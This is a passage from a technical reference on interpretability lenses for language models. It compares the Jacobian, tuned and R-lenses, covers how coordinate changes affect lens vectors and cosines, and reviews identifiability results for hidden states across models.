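$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\Big],\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial F}{\partial c}\Big]\Big) = \text{Cov}\big(y, (h, c)\big)\;\text{Cov}\big((h, c)\big)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side contains the coefficients from a regression of $y$ on $h$ and $c$ together. The average Jacobian is the coefficient on $h$ in this larger regression. Running the regression on a full model is infeasible because $c$ has about 520,000 entries (127 other positions, each with a width of 4,096), but backpropagation computes the coefficient directly.

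One could keep the version with $h$ alone by defining $f(h)$ as the average of $y$ over all texts that lead to the state $h$, but the Jacobian lens doesn't compute the derivative of this function. That derivative includes the way $c$ tends to change with $h$ from one text to another. In the numerical example with Gaussian states, $f(h) = 2h$, so its derivative equals the least-squares slope of 2.

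The omitted part may be especially large for effects on later positions. If a hidden state represents "Paris" as the likely next word, "Paris" often comes next, and the final states after it depend on that word. A regression of those later states on $h$ includes this association. The Jacobian lens holds the later tokens fixed and measures only the influence that reaches later positions through their attention to the earlier one.

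### Why tuned lenses seem to skip ahead

Omitted variables are one possible explanation for the complaint that tuned lenses skip ahead to the answer. When a direct map minimises the KL objective, its errors $p - q$ are uncorrelated with $h$, like least-squares residuals. The map therefore also uses clues in $h$ about information that reaches the output from elsewhere. A translator does the same as far as its frozen normalisation and unembedding allow.

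In a simple example, one entry $g$ of the hidden state is 1 in texts about Mars and 0 in others, and an entry $k$ at another position is 1 if the text asks for a colour and 0 otherwise. The model's score for "red" is $gk$ and its score for "Mars" is $g(1 - k)$. A colour is asked for in 60 per cent of texts about Mars but in only 1 per cent of all texts. A least-squares fit on $g$ gives slopes of 0.6 for "red" and 0.4 for "Mars", while the average Jacobian has entries of 0.01 for "red" and 0.99 for "Mars". The regression favours "red" because it compares texts about Mars with the rest, and most texts about Mars end in "red". The average Jacobian favours "Mars" because it measures the effect of a small increase in $g$ in a typical text, where no colour is asked for and the increase raises the score for "Mars".

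Gurnee and colleagues' evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows this pattern. They compare the readouts of the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six prompts, which they chose to illustrate the weaknesses of the logit and tuned lenses. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before giving its colour. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100. "Mars" also appears in the tuned lens readout, but at lower ranks.

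They also assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, always a single token that is not in the prompt and is not the predicted output. They scored each lens by how often the concept was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for a range of $k$. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens did worse than both, and recovered almost none of the concepts for word associations and poetry.

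These results show that the lenses estimate different quantities, but they are weaker evidence that the tuned lens is a bad map. The benchmark rewards a lens for showing something other than the model's output, whereas a tuned lens is trained to match that output. In the poetry prompts, the token after the examined position was a line break, so a tuned lens that worked perfectly would show a line break.

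It is also unclear whether the tuned lens finds an answer that the model has already computed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it uses early signals to predict what kind of token comes next, then shows the most likely token of that kind. If "red" is the most common answer to questions about colour, a KL-optimal map may show "red" for all such questions until the hidden state contains better information. The early "red" on the Mars prompt would then be correct by chance. Colour questions with less common answers could distinguish the two explanations, because a map that works this way would still show "red" at first.

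In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix seems to contribute very little. The lens's token vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, and without the learned bias the two lenses give nearly identical readouts. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens does not use its input in these layers. Training may instead have barely changed the matrix, since a tuned lens normally starts at the identity and stays near it in directions where the loss is almost flat. In that case, the comparison would describe an incompletely trained lens rather than the KL-optimal translator.

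The Jacobian lens also differs from the tuned lens in its target, because it averages effects on all later positions while the tuned lens aims only at the next word. This probably isn't the main reason their readouts differ. Gurnee and colleagues report qualitatively similar results when they count effects on the present position only. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues counted the layer-position pairs where the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. Using only same-position Jacobians lowered the average count from 18.7 to 17.1. The more likely cause is that the Jacobian lens uses derivatives while the tuned lens uses associations. Fitting a least-squares map to the same final states on the same prompts would test this directly.

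### What averaging keeps

The average also determines which directions the Jacobian lens can show. Ostrow and colleagues point out that the mean of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. For example,

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix on the left responds ten times as strongly to one direction as to the other, but their mean responds equally to both. To see whether this matters in practice, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, from a middle layer to the last layer one token later. They plotted the Jacobians' singular values in two dimensions and found that the mean Jacobian differs visibly from the individual ones.

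Their theory says which directions survive. Write $K_x(\tau)$ for the Jacobian from a source position in context $x$ to the final state $\tau$ tokens later. For an input direction $v$ of length one, they define a magnitude, a lag coherence and a context coherence:

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\|K_x(\tau)v\|, \qquad \rho_{\text{lag}}(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_x(\tau)v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\|K_x(\tau)v\|}, \qquad \rho_{\text{context}}(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}K_x(\tau)v\|}{\mathbb{E}_x\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_x(\tau)v\|}.$$

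The magnitude is the average size of the response to a small step along $v$. Lag coherence is 1 if the response is the same at every later position, and it falls as responses at different distances cancel. Context coherence measures the same kind of cancellation between texts. When we multiply the three, the denominators cancel and leave

$$\|\bar{J}v\| = a(v)\,\rho_{\text{lag}}(v)\,\rho_{\text{context}}(v).$$

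The largest singular value of the average Jacobian is the maximum of this product over all $v$. Each later singular direction maximises the product among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones.

Suppose a unit step along $v$ always moves the final state by 2, but the movement one token later is perpendicular to the movement two tokens later. Averaging over these two lags leaves a response of length $\sqrt{2}$, so the lag coherence is 0.71. If the response also has the opposite sign in one context out of four, the context coherence is 0.5. $\bar{J}v$ then has length 0.71, about a third of the true response in any single case. If the sign were reversed in half the contexts, $\bar{J}v$ would be zero even though the direction mattered in every text. A low score in the Jacobian lens is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a direction.

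Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of a lag-coherent feature, and word type as an example of one that changes too quickly to be lag-coherent. They use this distinction to explain a result from Gurnee and colleagues, who told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "orange" at a token in the middle of the sentence, as one would expect if the concept stays relevant from token to token.

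None of the factors depends on how much the hidden states vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove with a two-dimensional example that a direction selected by the average Jacobian can account for almost all of the variance or almost none. If the states barely vary along a direction, the training data constrain a fitted lens only weakly along it, but that direction can still have the largest singular value in the Jacobian lens.

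The directions that survive also shape the lens vectors of individual words. If $\bar{J}$ has singular values $\sigma_i$ with output directions $u_i$ and input directions $v_i$, and $w$ is a token's unembedding row, then the token's lens vector is

$$\bar{J}^\top w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot w)\,v_i.$$

A direction with a large singular value therefore contributes strongly to the vector of every token whose unembedding row aligns with its output.

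Small transformers with known latent states mostly ranked directions as the theory predicts. However, the theory's lags start at $\tau = 1$, so it omits the effect on the present position, which Gurnee and colleagues include in the published lens. The same-position Jacobians contribute a good deal, since removing them in Yan and colleagues' experiments lowered the recall of intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 15.0. The product formula still holds if the lags start at zero.

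### Changing what the average covers

Because the corpus is part of the definition, a different corpus gives a different estimand even when the model is the same. For $f(h) = h^3$ and a normal $h$ with mean zero, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the average derivative from 3 to 12. In the Mars example, a corpus in which half the texts ask for a colour would raise the average derivative for "red" from 0.01 to 0.5.

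Gurnee and colleagues tried other text distributions and excluded certain positions, but neither change meaningfully improved performance. They also compared five recipes for the Jacobian, each with mean and median averaging, and found fairly consistent scores. Stopping the gradient through the attention weights sometimes strengthened the effects of ablating a concept. As with the GPT-2 lenses of different rank, matrices with similar scores can still differ.

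The default uniform average is a poor choice for models that process images and text together. Image tokens often far outnumber text tokens in these models, so the average mainly describes how image positions behave. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the lens to these models by averaging within image, text and template tokens separately, giving each group equal weight, and counting effects on text positions only. For an input with 1,000 image tokens, 50 text tokens and 20 template tokens, this raises the weight of the text sources from about 5 per cent to a third.

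Yan and colleagues tried to improve the readouts by averaging over only the pairs of positions with the largest squared Jacobian norms, after finding that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Keeping the top 20 per cent of pairs raised recall of intermediate concepts on Qwen3-8B from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the top 1 per cent lowered it to 16.5. Because the filter selects pairs by the size of their derivatives, the filtered lens describes what hidden states do where their influence is unusually strong. It isn't a more precise estimate of the original average, although Yan and colleagues describe the excluded positions as noise.

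Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply the Jacobian at lag $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. At $\omega = 0$ this gives the usual average, which emphasises slowly changing information. Other frequencies emphasise features whose effects rotate or alternate from token to token, and might reveal syntax that the standard lens averages away.

### The R-lens

Another variant keeps the averaging but changes the derivative. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suspected that errors accumulate as the gradient passes back through many layers. They borrowed rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. During the backward pass, they hold constant the divisor in the residual stream's RMSNorm layers and the factor $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ in the activation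 function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$. Where a layer multiplies two branches, they give each branch half of the gradient, and they leave attention unchanged.

At $z = -2$, the derivative of SiLU is $-0.09$, so a small increase in $z$ slightly lowers the output. The R-lens instead uses the secant slope $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, which is the slope of the line from the origin to that point on the curve. Multiplying the secant slope by $z$ gives the function's exact value, which multiplying the derivative by $z$ generally doesn't. For $f(h) = h^3$, the secant slope is $h^2$. Its average for a standard normal $h$ is 1, while the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3, so the R-lens estimates a different quantity from either.

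Secants have an advantage here because a lens multiplies the whole hidden state rather than a small change to it. Doubling $x$ leaves $\text{RMSNorm}(x)$ unchanged, so the ordinary Jacobian of the normalisation maps $x$ to zero. If the divisor is treated as a constant, the resulting matrix maps $x$ to $\text{RMSNorm}(x)$. Golden applied similar rules to attention as well and reproduced a model's final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, but only for the input at which he had computed the matrices. The ordinary Jacobian failed to reproduce that vector. The R-lens averages over inputs and leaves attention unchanged, so it is not guaranteed to reproduce the model's output.

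Blank and colleagues found that the R-lens recovered intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens on all the models they tried except the smallest of each architecture. The gain was largest for the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. They also removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden states on 30 multi-step questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens or logit lens direction.

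They conclude that early layers contain concepts the model could put into words, and that the Jacobian lens misses them. The removal experiment supports this because it changed the model's answers. The readout is weaker evidence, since an R-lens coefficient no longer measures the effect of a small change and can even have the opposite sign from that effect, as it does for SiLU at $z = -2$. The R-lens and the Jacobian lens can each be unique and correctly computed, yet give different results for whether "Japan" is present at layer 2.

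## Coordinates, angles and comparisons between models

The hidden state's coordinates are partly arbitrary, even after a researcher has decided which quantity a lens should estimate. If we change all of a network's hidden states and adjust its weights to match, the word probabilities stay exactly the same. The lens still shows the same words, but the angles between its vectors may change. Researchers often use those angles to judge whether a model represents two words similarly.

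### Changing the coordinates of the residual stream

Take an invertible $d \times d$ matrix $R$ and replace every hidden state $h$ by $Rh$. To keep the network working, multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $R$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^{-1}$ on the right. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, each layer then computes what it did before and adds $R$ times its old output. A translator that used to map $h$ to $Lh + b$ must now map $Rh$ to $R(Lh + b)$, so

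$$L' = RLR^{-1}, \qquad b' = Rb.$$

The unembedding becomes $W_U R^{-1}$, and the vocabulary scores $W_U R^{-1} R(Lh + b) = W_U(Lh + b)$ don't change. The average Jacobian becomes $R\bar{J}R^{-1}$, and the least-squares slope becomes $RW^*R^{-1}$.

Normalisation restricts the choice of $R$. Fold the gain $\gamma$ into the matrix that follows, so that RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, and write $W$ for that matrix. The new network needs a matrix $W'$ with

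$$\frac{W'Rx}{\text{RMS}(Rx)} = \frac{Wx}{\text{RMS}(x)} \quad \text{for every } x.$$

So $W'Rx$ is always a multiple of $Wx$. If $W$ has rank $d$, then by the eigenvector argument we used for translators, this multiple is a constant $c$, and $\text{RMS}(Rx) = c\,\text{RMS}(x)$ for every $x$. This requires $R = cQ$, where $c$ is positive and $Q$ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). Every such matrix works if we ignore the small constant $\varepsilon$.

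With LayerNorm, the possible matrices are $R = cQ + \mathbf{1}_d u^\top$, where $Q$ is orthogonal and leaves the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}_d$ fixed, and $u$ is any vector that keeps $R$ invertible. The term with $u$ adds the same number to every entry of the hidden state, and LayerNorm subtracts it. If we move the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, all hidden states have mean zero, RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm, and any rotation is possible.

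Could each layer have its own coordinates? Suppose we multiply the states at layer $\ell$ by $R_\ell$ and those at the next layer by $R_{\ell+1}$. The skip connection, which carries the running sum past the layer, delivers $R_\ell h_\ell$, so the layer itself would have to add

$$R_{\ell+1}F_\ell(h_\ell) + (R_{\ell+1} - R_\ell)\,h_\ell.$$

The last term doubles when $h_\ell$ doubles. A standard layer can't produce such a term, because it receives only the normalised state, which doesn't change. The two matrices must therefore be equal, so the same $R$ applies to all layers. A standard transformer could thus only approximate the network in *interpreting GPT* that rotates its hidden state at every layer, for example if the hidden states all had similar lengths.

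The identity map in the logit lens is meaningful because the layers share this $R$. If each layer had its own matrix, a translator $L$ from layer $\ell$ to the last layer would become $R_L L R_\ell^{-1}$, and the identity could become any rotation. With a shared $R$, $RIR^{-1} = I$, so the logit lens is the same in all permitted coordinates. The rank of $L - I$ doesn't depend on the coordinates either, since $RLR^{-1} - I = R(L - I)R^{-1}$. Using a low-rank lens therefore means making the same assumption about the model in any permitted coordinates.

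An attention head has no internal skip connection, and usually no normalisation, to limit the choice of coordinates for its queries, keys and values. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that we can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible $\Lambda$ and its key matrix by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ without changing the attention scores. (Rotary position encodings reduce this freedom but don't remove it.) One of their examples, KeyDiff, saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, so it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. Value vectors have the same freedom, because $\Lambda$ in the value matrix cancels against $\Lambda^{-1}$ in the output matrix. A direct map fitted to value vectors therefore has arbitrary angles, and it is safer to fit the map to the head's output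 to the residual stream.

### How lens vectors change

If $a$ is a token's lens vector, the token's score before normalisation is $a \cdot h$, leaving out the bias. The new lens vector $a'$ must satisfy $a' \cdot Rh = a \cdot h$ for every $h$, so

$$a' = R^{-\top}a.$$

A steering vector $v$, which researchers add to the hidden state, becomes $Rv$ instead. Doubling all hidden states doubles every steering vector and halves every lens vector. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that turns readout vectors into steering vectors consistently in all coordinates is the one that sends everything to zero. But if $R = cQ$, the two kinds of vector rotate together, since $R^{-\top} = Q/c$. A lens vector then gives a consistent direction for steering, but its length doesn't determine how far to steer.

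Cosines between lens vectors survive such an $R$, but they don't survive a general one. Take two tokens with lens vectors $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (1, -1)$, which are orthogonal, and measure the second entry of the hidden state in units a tenth as large:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a' = (1,\, 0.1), \qquad b' = (1,\, -0.1).$$

The state $(2, 1)$ becomes $(2, 10)$, and the scores are 3 and 1 in both coordinate systems. But the cosine between the lens vectors rises from 0 to 0.98, and the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to about 11. If $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ were steering vectors, they would instead become $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, with a cosine of $-0.98$.

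RMSNorm rules out this $R$ for the residual stream, but researchers apply such a rescaling themselves whenever they standardise the entries of the hidden state before analysing it. The gain $\gamma$ of the final normalisation also allows rescaling. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, we can multiply entry $i$ of $\gamma$ by any nonzero $s_i$ and divide column $i$ of $W_U$ by $s_i$ without changing any output. This can change the angles between the rows of $W_U$, but it leaves $W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues leave $\gamma$ out of their definition of lens vectors, so the cosines between their vectors depend on how training happened to divide the scale between the gain and the unembedding. This favours the definition by Braun and colleagues, which includes $\gamma$.

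With LayerNorm, the term $\mathbf{1}_d u^\top$ can also change angles between lens vectors that aren't orthogonal to $\mathbf{1}_d$. The logit lens's vectors are orthogonal to $\mathbf{1}_d$ once we include the subtraction of the mean, but a fitted translator's vectors may not be, because the translator can use the average entry of $h$, which every later layer of the model discards.

Yao and colleagues group common quantities by which changes leave them unaffected. The table below adds the properties of a translator, which follow from $L' = RLR^{-1}$.

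| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible $R$ | rank of the hidden states' covariance; whether one subspace contains another; eigenvalues of $L$; rank of $L - I$ |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | also cosines, leading principal directions, effective rank, singular values of $L$ |
| Rotation only | also lengths of lens vectors, distances between hidden states, size of a steering vector |

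Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network has definite angles, even if other networks could compute the same function. But they argue that these angles are facts about the weights and the training run. To attribute them to anything more general, one would have to find the same angles in networks trained with other seeds.

### Choosing an inner product

A cosine depends on an inner product $a^\top S b$, where $S$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The ordinary cosine uses $S = I$. If we want a value that is the same in all coordinates, we need an $S$ that becomes $RSR^\top$ when the hidden states become $Rh$, because then

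$$(R^{-\top}a)^\top (RSR^\top)(R^{-\top}b) = a^\top S b.$$

The covariance $\Sigma$ of the hidden states transforms in this way. With $S = \Sigma$, the inner product of two lens vectors is the covariance of the two tokens' scores over the corpus, and their cosine is the correlation of those scores. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the entries are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Multiplying the second entry by 10 then standardises the state, so the cosine of 0.98 is the correlation between the scores. The two scores almost always rise and fall together, even though the original cosine was 0. Using $\Sigma$ makes the angles depend on the corpus, so a set of texts about pets and a set of legal contracts would give different angles between "cat" and "dog".

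In 2024 Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product, which depends on the vocabulary instead of a corpus. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates at the output. The softmax probabilities stay the same if we subtract any fixed vector from all token vectors, multiply the results by an invertible matrix, and multiply the final states by the inverse transpose of that matrix. The probabilities therefore don't determine which matrix to use. Park and colleagues choose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are orthogonal. To compute the inner product, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, which leads to $S = C^{-1}$, where $C$ is the covariance of the token vectors. The matrix $S$ also transforms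 in the required way.

The assumption gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the". Yao and colleagues, following Golechha and colleagues, also object that orthogonality under this inner product is weak evidence about concepts. Using $C^{-1}$ amounts to whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the token vectors the same variance in every direction, and whitening can itself produce orthogonality. In an extreme case, $d$ linearly independent vectors become exactly orthogonal, whatever they stand for, when whitened using their own average products without subtracting the mean. High dimension has a similar effect, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

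Anyone who uses the ordinary inner product assumes that Euclidean length is meaningful in the given coordinates. RMSNorm provides some basis for this assumption because it divides by that length. But the division rescales all scores by the same factor, so it gives no reason to think that orthogonal lens vectors represent unrelated words.

### Two models with the same predictions

So far we have changed a network's coordinates by hand. Now suppose that two separately trained models give the same probability to every next token after every text. How different can their hidden states be? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for the last step before the softmax. They consider any model of the form

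$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}}{\sum_u e^{f(x) \cdot g(u)}}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the normalised final hidden state and $g(y)$ is the unembedding's row for token $y$. Let a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$ of the same width, give the same probabilities. If we divide the probability of $y$ by that of a fixed token $y_0$, the sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

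$$(g(y) - g(y_0)) \cdot f(x) = (g'(y) - g'(y_0)) \cdot f'(x).$$

Choose $d$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_d$ and stack the differences $g(y_i) - g(y_0)$ as the rows of a matrix $T$, with $T'$ for the second model. Then $Tf(x) = T'f'(x)$ for every text. If both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = Rf(x), \qquad R = T'^{-1}T,$$

with the same $R$ for every text. If the final states also span the space, it follows that the token differences in the second model are $R^{-\top}(g(y) - g(y_0))$, the same rule as for lens vectors.

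The diversity condition requires the token differences and the final states to span all $d$ dimensions. Roeder and colleagues consider it mild, because vectors that start from random values have zero probability of being exactly dependent, though they can still be nearly dependent. In GPT-2, changes in the final state along the unembedding's last dozen or so singular directions hardly affect the logits, so $T$ is barely invertible. The theorem still holds, but along those directions a tiny difference in log probabilities would correspond to a large difference in the final states.

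The theorem allows any invertible $R$, because it assumes nothing about $f$. If both models end in RMSNorm and we fold the gains into the unembeddings, we can say more. All final states then satisfy $\|f(x)\|^2 = d$ and $\|Rf(x)\|^2 = d$, so

$$f(x)^\top(R^\top R - I)f(x) = 0$$

for every text. Unless the final states happen to satisfy some such quadratic equation with a nonzero matrix, $R^\top R = I$ and $R$ is orthogonal. Two models of this kind with exactly the same predictions would also agree on the angles between their final states.

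Marconato and colleagues remove the diversity condition and allow the models to have different widths. A model's predictions can be written as a table with one row per text and one column per token, where each entry is the log-odds of that token against $y_0$. The table is the product of a matrix of final states and a matrix of token differences. Its rank $r$, which they call the model's effective complexity, depends only on the probabilities. A model of width 768 and one of width 4,096 can have the same predictions only if this rank is at most 768. If two products give the same table, an invertible $r \times r$ matrix relates their factors after removing the parts that cancel in the product. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same distribution if and only if such linear maps relate their final states and their token differences on the relevant $r$-dimensional subspaces.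 Outside these subspaces, the final states can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

It follows that equivalent models must share some linear patterns. In many language models, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the relevant subspace, these differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" after every text. This condition depends only on the probabilities, so if one model has the pattern, all equivalent models do. The same holds for some linear probes, which are linear maps that researchers train to read a property from a hidden state. Suppose the final state after a text linearly predicts whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" if someone appended "Is the text written in English?".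 Then the final states of every equivalent model also predict that model's answer linearly, provided that the directions involved lie in the relevant subspaces.

Equivalent models need not share lengths, angles or the ranking of directions by variance. Marconato and colleagues find it puzzling, then, that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the directions with the most variance, since the theorem would allow large distortions outside the relevant subspace to dominate such plots. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training favours some equivalent models over others.

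### Models with nearly the same predictions

No two separately trained language models have exactly the same distribution. Marconato and colleagues note that they cannot both match the true distribution of text either, because softmax gives every sequence a positive probability and some sequences never occur. The theorems would apply in practice only if similar predictions implied similar final states, up to a linear map.

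Two models whose output distributions are close in KL divergence need not have final states that are close to linearly related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct a counterexample in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* In the first model, all token vectors have the same length $\rho$, and each final state is closest in direction to one token's vector. The second model assigns the same vectors to different tokens and moves the final states to match. As $\rho$ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the same token, and the divergence between them goes to zero. But the clusters of final states have different neighbours in the two models, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical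 correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map relates two sets of vectors and 0 if they are uncorrelated, never exceeded 0.001.

The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the log-odds of all tokens equally, while the KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable tokens. For the same reason, a direct map's rows for rare tokens are hard to determine.

Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged clusters in trained networks. They trained an image classifier with two-dimensional final states twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one run, and between the automobile and horse clusters in the other. The average canonical correlation was 0.55. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. Two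 dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, and the arrangement of clusters in thousands of dimensions need not be so constrained.

To get a positive result, they define another distance between distributions, based on the variance of differences in log probability, with all tokens weighted equally. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, their measure of dissimilarity between final states is at most $2d\epsilon$. For a width of 4,096, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00012, and even the CIFAR-10 classifiers weren't close enough for it to apply. In experiments on synthetic data with networks of 16 to 256 units per layer, wider networks learned distributions that were closer by this distance, and their final states were more similar.

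There is also a bound for the KL divergence if no probability falls below some $\tau$. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) the dissimilarity is at most

$$\frac{|\log \tau|}{\sqrt{\tau}}\,\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

times factors that don't involve $\tau$ or the divergence. With $\tau = 10^{-6}$ and a divergence of $10^{-10}$, this expression is 0.14. Language models give many tokens much smaller probabilities than $10^{-6}$, so an ordinary comparison of two models by KL divergence tells us little about their final states.

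### Latent concepts

The theorems above compare models with each other. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to relate final states to the concepts behind the text. They assume that a set of discrete concepts $c$, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the text $x$ and the next token $y$, and that $x$ and $y$ are independent once the concepts are given. Bayes' rule then gives

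$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

for every possible combination of concepts $c$. Average this over $c$ with weights $p(c \mid y)$, subtract the same expression for $y_0$, and assume that the model has learned the true probabilities. The left side becomes $(g(y) - g(y_0)) \cdot f(x)$. With $d$ tokens that satisfy the diversity condition, we can solve for the final state:

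$$f(x) = K\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + e - \text{remainder}, \qquad K = T^{-1}P.$$

The vector in brackets has one entry for each combination of concepts, $e$ is a constant vector, and the entries of $P$ are the differences $p(c_i \mid y_j) - p(c_i \mid y_0)$. If the remainder is negligible, the final state is a linear function of how probable each combination of concepts is given the text.

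To make the remainder small, Liu and colleagues assume that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, that $p(c \mid y)$ hardly differs among the chosen tokens, and that $p(c \mid x, y)$ doesn't differ by large factors between them. The assumption about $p(c \mid y)$ works against the result, because the entries of $P$ are the same differences that it requires to be small. As these entries shrink, the part of the log-odds that depends on the concepts also shrinks, unless some combinations of concepts are extremely improbable given the text.

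Liu and colleagues report that results on simulated data and on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models are consistent with their theorem. Even if the theorem holds exactly, we can't in general recover the probabilities of all combinations of concepts from the final hidden state, because there can be more combinations than dimensions. For example, thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, twice the number of dimensions in LLaMA-3-8B's hidden state.

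### Intermediate layers

Lenses are mostly used on intermediate layers, where models that make the same predictions can still differ. In the small "yes" and "no" model at the start of this reference, the hidden state is $(h_1, h_2)$, and a later attention layer adds a copy of $h_1$ from an earlier position. A second model could hold $(0, 0)$ at this layer and have the later attention layer copy both numbers from earlier positions. The final log-odds are $h_1 + h_2$ in both models. A lens fitted to the first model predicts the output perfectly, but a lens can't do this in the second because the hidden state is the same for every input.

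The proof for final states works because the softmax receives linear functions of them, whereas later layers process intermediate states nonlinearly. An experiment by Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, suggests that this difference matters. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 per cent. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. Networks that solve the same task can therefore differ in whether a linear map can recover the answer from their hidden states.

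Roeder and colleagues compared the final states and three earlier layers of four GPT-2 models on about 2,000 sentences. The final states were more strongly correlated across models than the earlier layers were, as one would expect from their theorem. However, before computing the correlations, they kept only the directions with the most variance, up to 768. Yao and colleagues note that this step of the method is not invariant under general linear maps. Part of the difference between layers could therefore come from how unevenly their hidden states vary across directions.

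Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the theory to intermediate layers under an additional condition. Write the model as $g \circ f$, where $f$ now maps the input to an intermediate representation and $g$ is the rest of the network. They require that $g$ stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1 + \Lambda$. If two training runs give the same outputs, their intermediate representations then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

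$$c_D\sqrt{2\Lambda + \Lambda^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. The expression under the root has a simple origin. To get from one run's representation to the other's, we can apply one run's $g$ and then undo the other's. Together these steps change distances by a factor of at most $(1 + \Lambda)^2$, which exceeds 1 by $2\Lambda + \Lambda^2$. If $\Lambda$ is zero, distances don't change at all, and the map between the representations is rigid.

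This condition is very demanding for language models. It fails if the hidden state holds anything that later layers ignore, because two states that differ only in that respect lead to the same output. The bound is also too loose to be useful if the output responds much more strongly to some directions than to others, as Mudarisov and colleagues found at almost every layer. If a small step in one direction changes the output by ten times the step's size, $\Lambda$ is at least 9, and the bound is about 22 times as large as for $\Lambda = 0.1$. Attention also makes the theorem harder to apply, because the rest of the network takes the hidden states at all positions as input. The theorem would have to treat them as one representation, while a lens uses only one of them.

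Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that common regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances. They also show that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, can remove most of the remaining rotation. When this works, separate training runs give nearly the same directions, except for their order and sign. They call this agreement statistical identifiability and distinguish it from structural identifiability, which requires the directions to match the factors that generated the data.

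## Decomposing a hidden state into a few words

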